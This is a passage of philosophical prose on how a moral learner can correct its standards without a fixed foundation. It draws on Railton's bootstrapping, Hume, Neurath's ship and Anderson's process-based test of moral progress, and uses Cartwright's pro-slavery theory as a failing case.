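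Railton describes a similar process in infants. A baby cannot check whether her eyes are reliable without using her eyes or other senses, which she has not checked either. She has to begin by trusting them, and she then learns from her mistakes when to trust them less. Railton calls this bootstrapping, and stresses that the initial trust is open to revision. He finds a related argument in Hume, who saw that people could never begin to apply rules if they needed another rule to apply each one. For Hume, they begin with a natural tendency to extend patterns they have observed, and then correct their expectations through experience.

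This answers the demand for a standard that nobody has to question, since people have no such standard for their eyesight or for arithmetic. Step 4 of the objection also need not go on forever, because a learner needs a further standard only when it has reason to doubt its current one.

But a repair to Neurath's ship may not improve it. The person in the suffrage example made their beliefs consistent by concluding that no woman should have the vote. Railton's infant also has an advantage over a moral learner, because a baby who misjudges the distance to a toy finds out by missing it. A landlord may live comfortably for the rest of his life without finding out that he misjudged what he owes to a Roma family.

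In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson proposes assessing a moral change by how it came about, which avoids assuming that one's own view is right. If people changed a norm because they had reduced a bias or tried a new way of living, there is reason to think the new norm is better. Cartwright's theory does badly by this test, since it protected the interests of the people who believed it and enslaved people had no chance to answer it.

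Someone still has to decide what counts as a bias, so the test does not end the regress. But people with opposed moral views agree on that question more often than on the moral dispute itself. Even many slaveholders would have accepted that nobody should judge their own case, though they did not apply this to themselves. A learner that applied this principle would discount the slaveholders' verdicts on slavery and look for evidence from the people they had enslaved.
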